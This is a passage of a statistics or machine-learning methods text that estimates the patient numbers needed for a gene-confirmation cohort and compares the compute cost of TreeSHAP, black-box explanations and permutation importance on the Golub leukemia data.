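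The second cohort can be fairly small because only a few genes need testing. If eight genes survive, about 45 new patients give an 80% chance of confirming a gene with a true correlation of 0.5, after correcting for eight tests. A correlation of 0.3 would require about 136. Golub's team had a second cohort in their 34 new samples, but pooling all 72 patients leaves none for confirmation. New patients from another hospital are best, since a second group measured in the same laboratory could have the same measurement errors.

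TreeSHAP is fast enough for this plan. With 100 trees of 64 leaves and 36 reference patients, explaining one patient takes about 230,000 steps. Explaining all 72 patients after each of the 500 refits would take 8.3 billion steps. The real number should be lower, because XGBoost's default settings allow at most nine leaves per tree when there are 36 training patients. Training takes longer than explaining. At one second per model, the 50,000 models needed with the shuffles would take 14 hours on one processor core.

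Explaining a black-box model using ten orderings, 36 reference patients and 36 held-out patients takes 92 million row predictions per refit, or 46 billion for all 500 refits. The table compares the time needed for the explanations alone.

| | TreeSHAP, a billion steps a second | Black box, a million rows a second | Black box, a thousand rows a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 refits | 8 seconds | 13 hours | 1.5 years |
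| 500 refits plus 99 shuffles | 14 minutes | 53 days | 146 years |

The full plan would therefore take too long for a slow black-box model on a single machine. Permutation importance, which needs no reference set, would reduce the time for the 500 refits to about 15 days at a thousand rows a second, but the shuffles would still take four years. A researcher with such a model could use boosted trees to choose the genes and the slower model only for predictions. SHAP would then explain why the trees chose those genes, but the slower model may rely on different ones.
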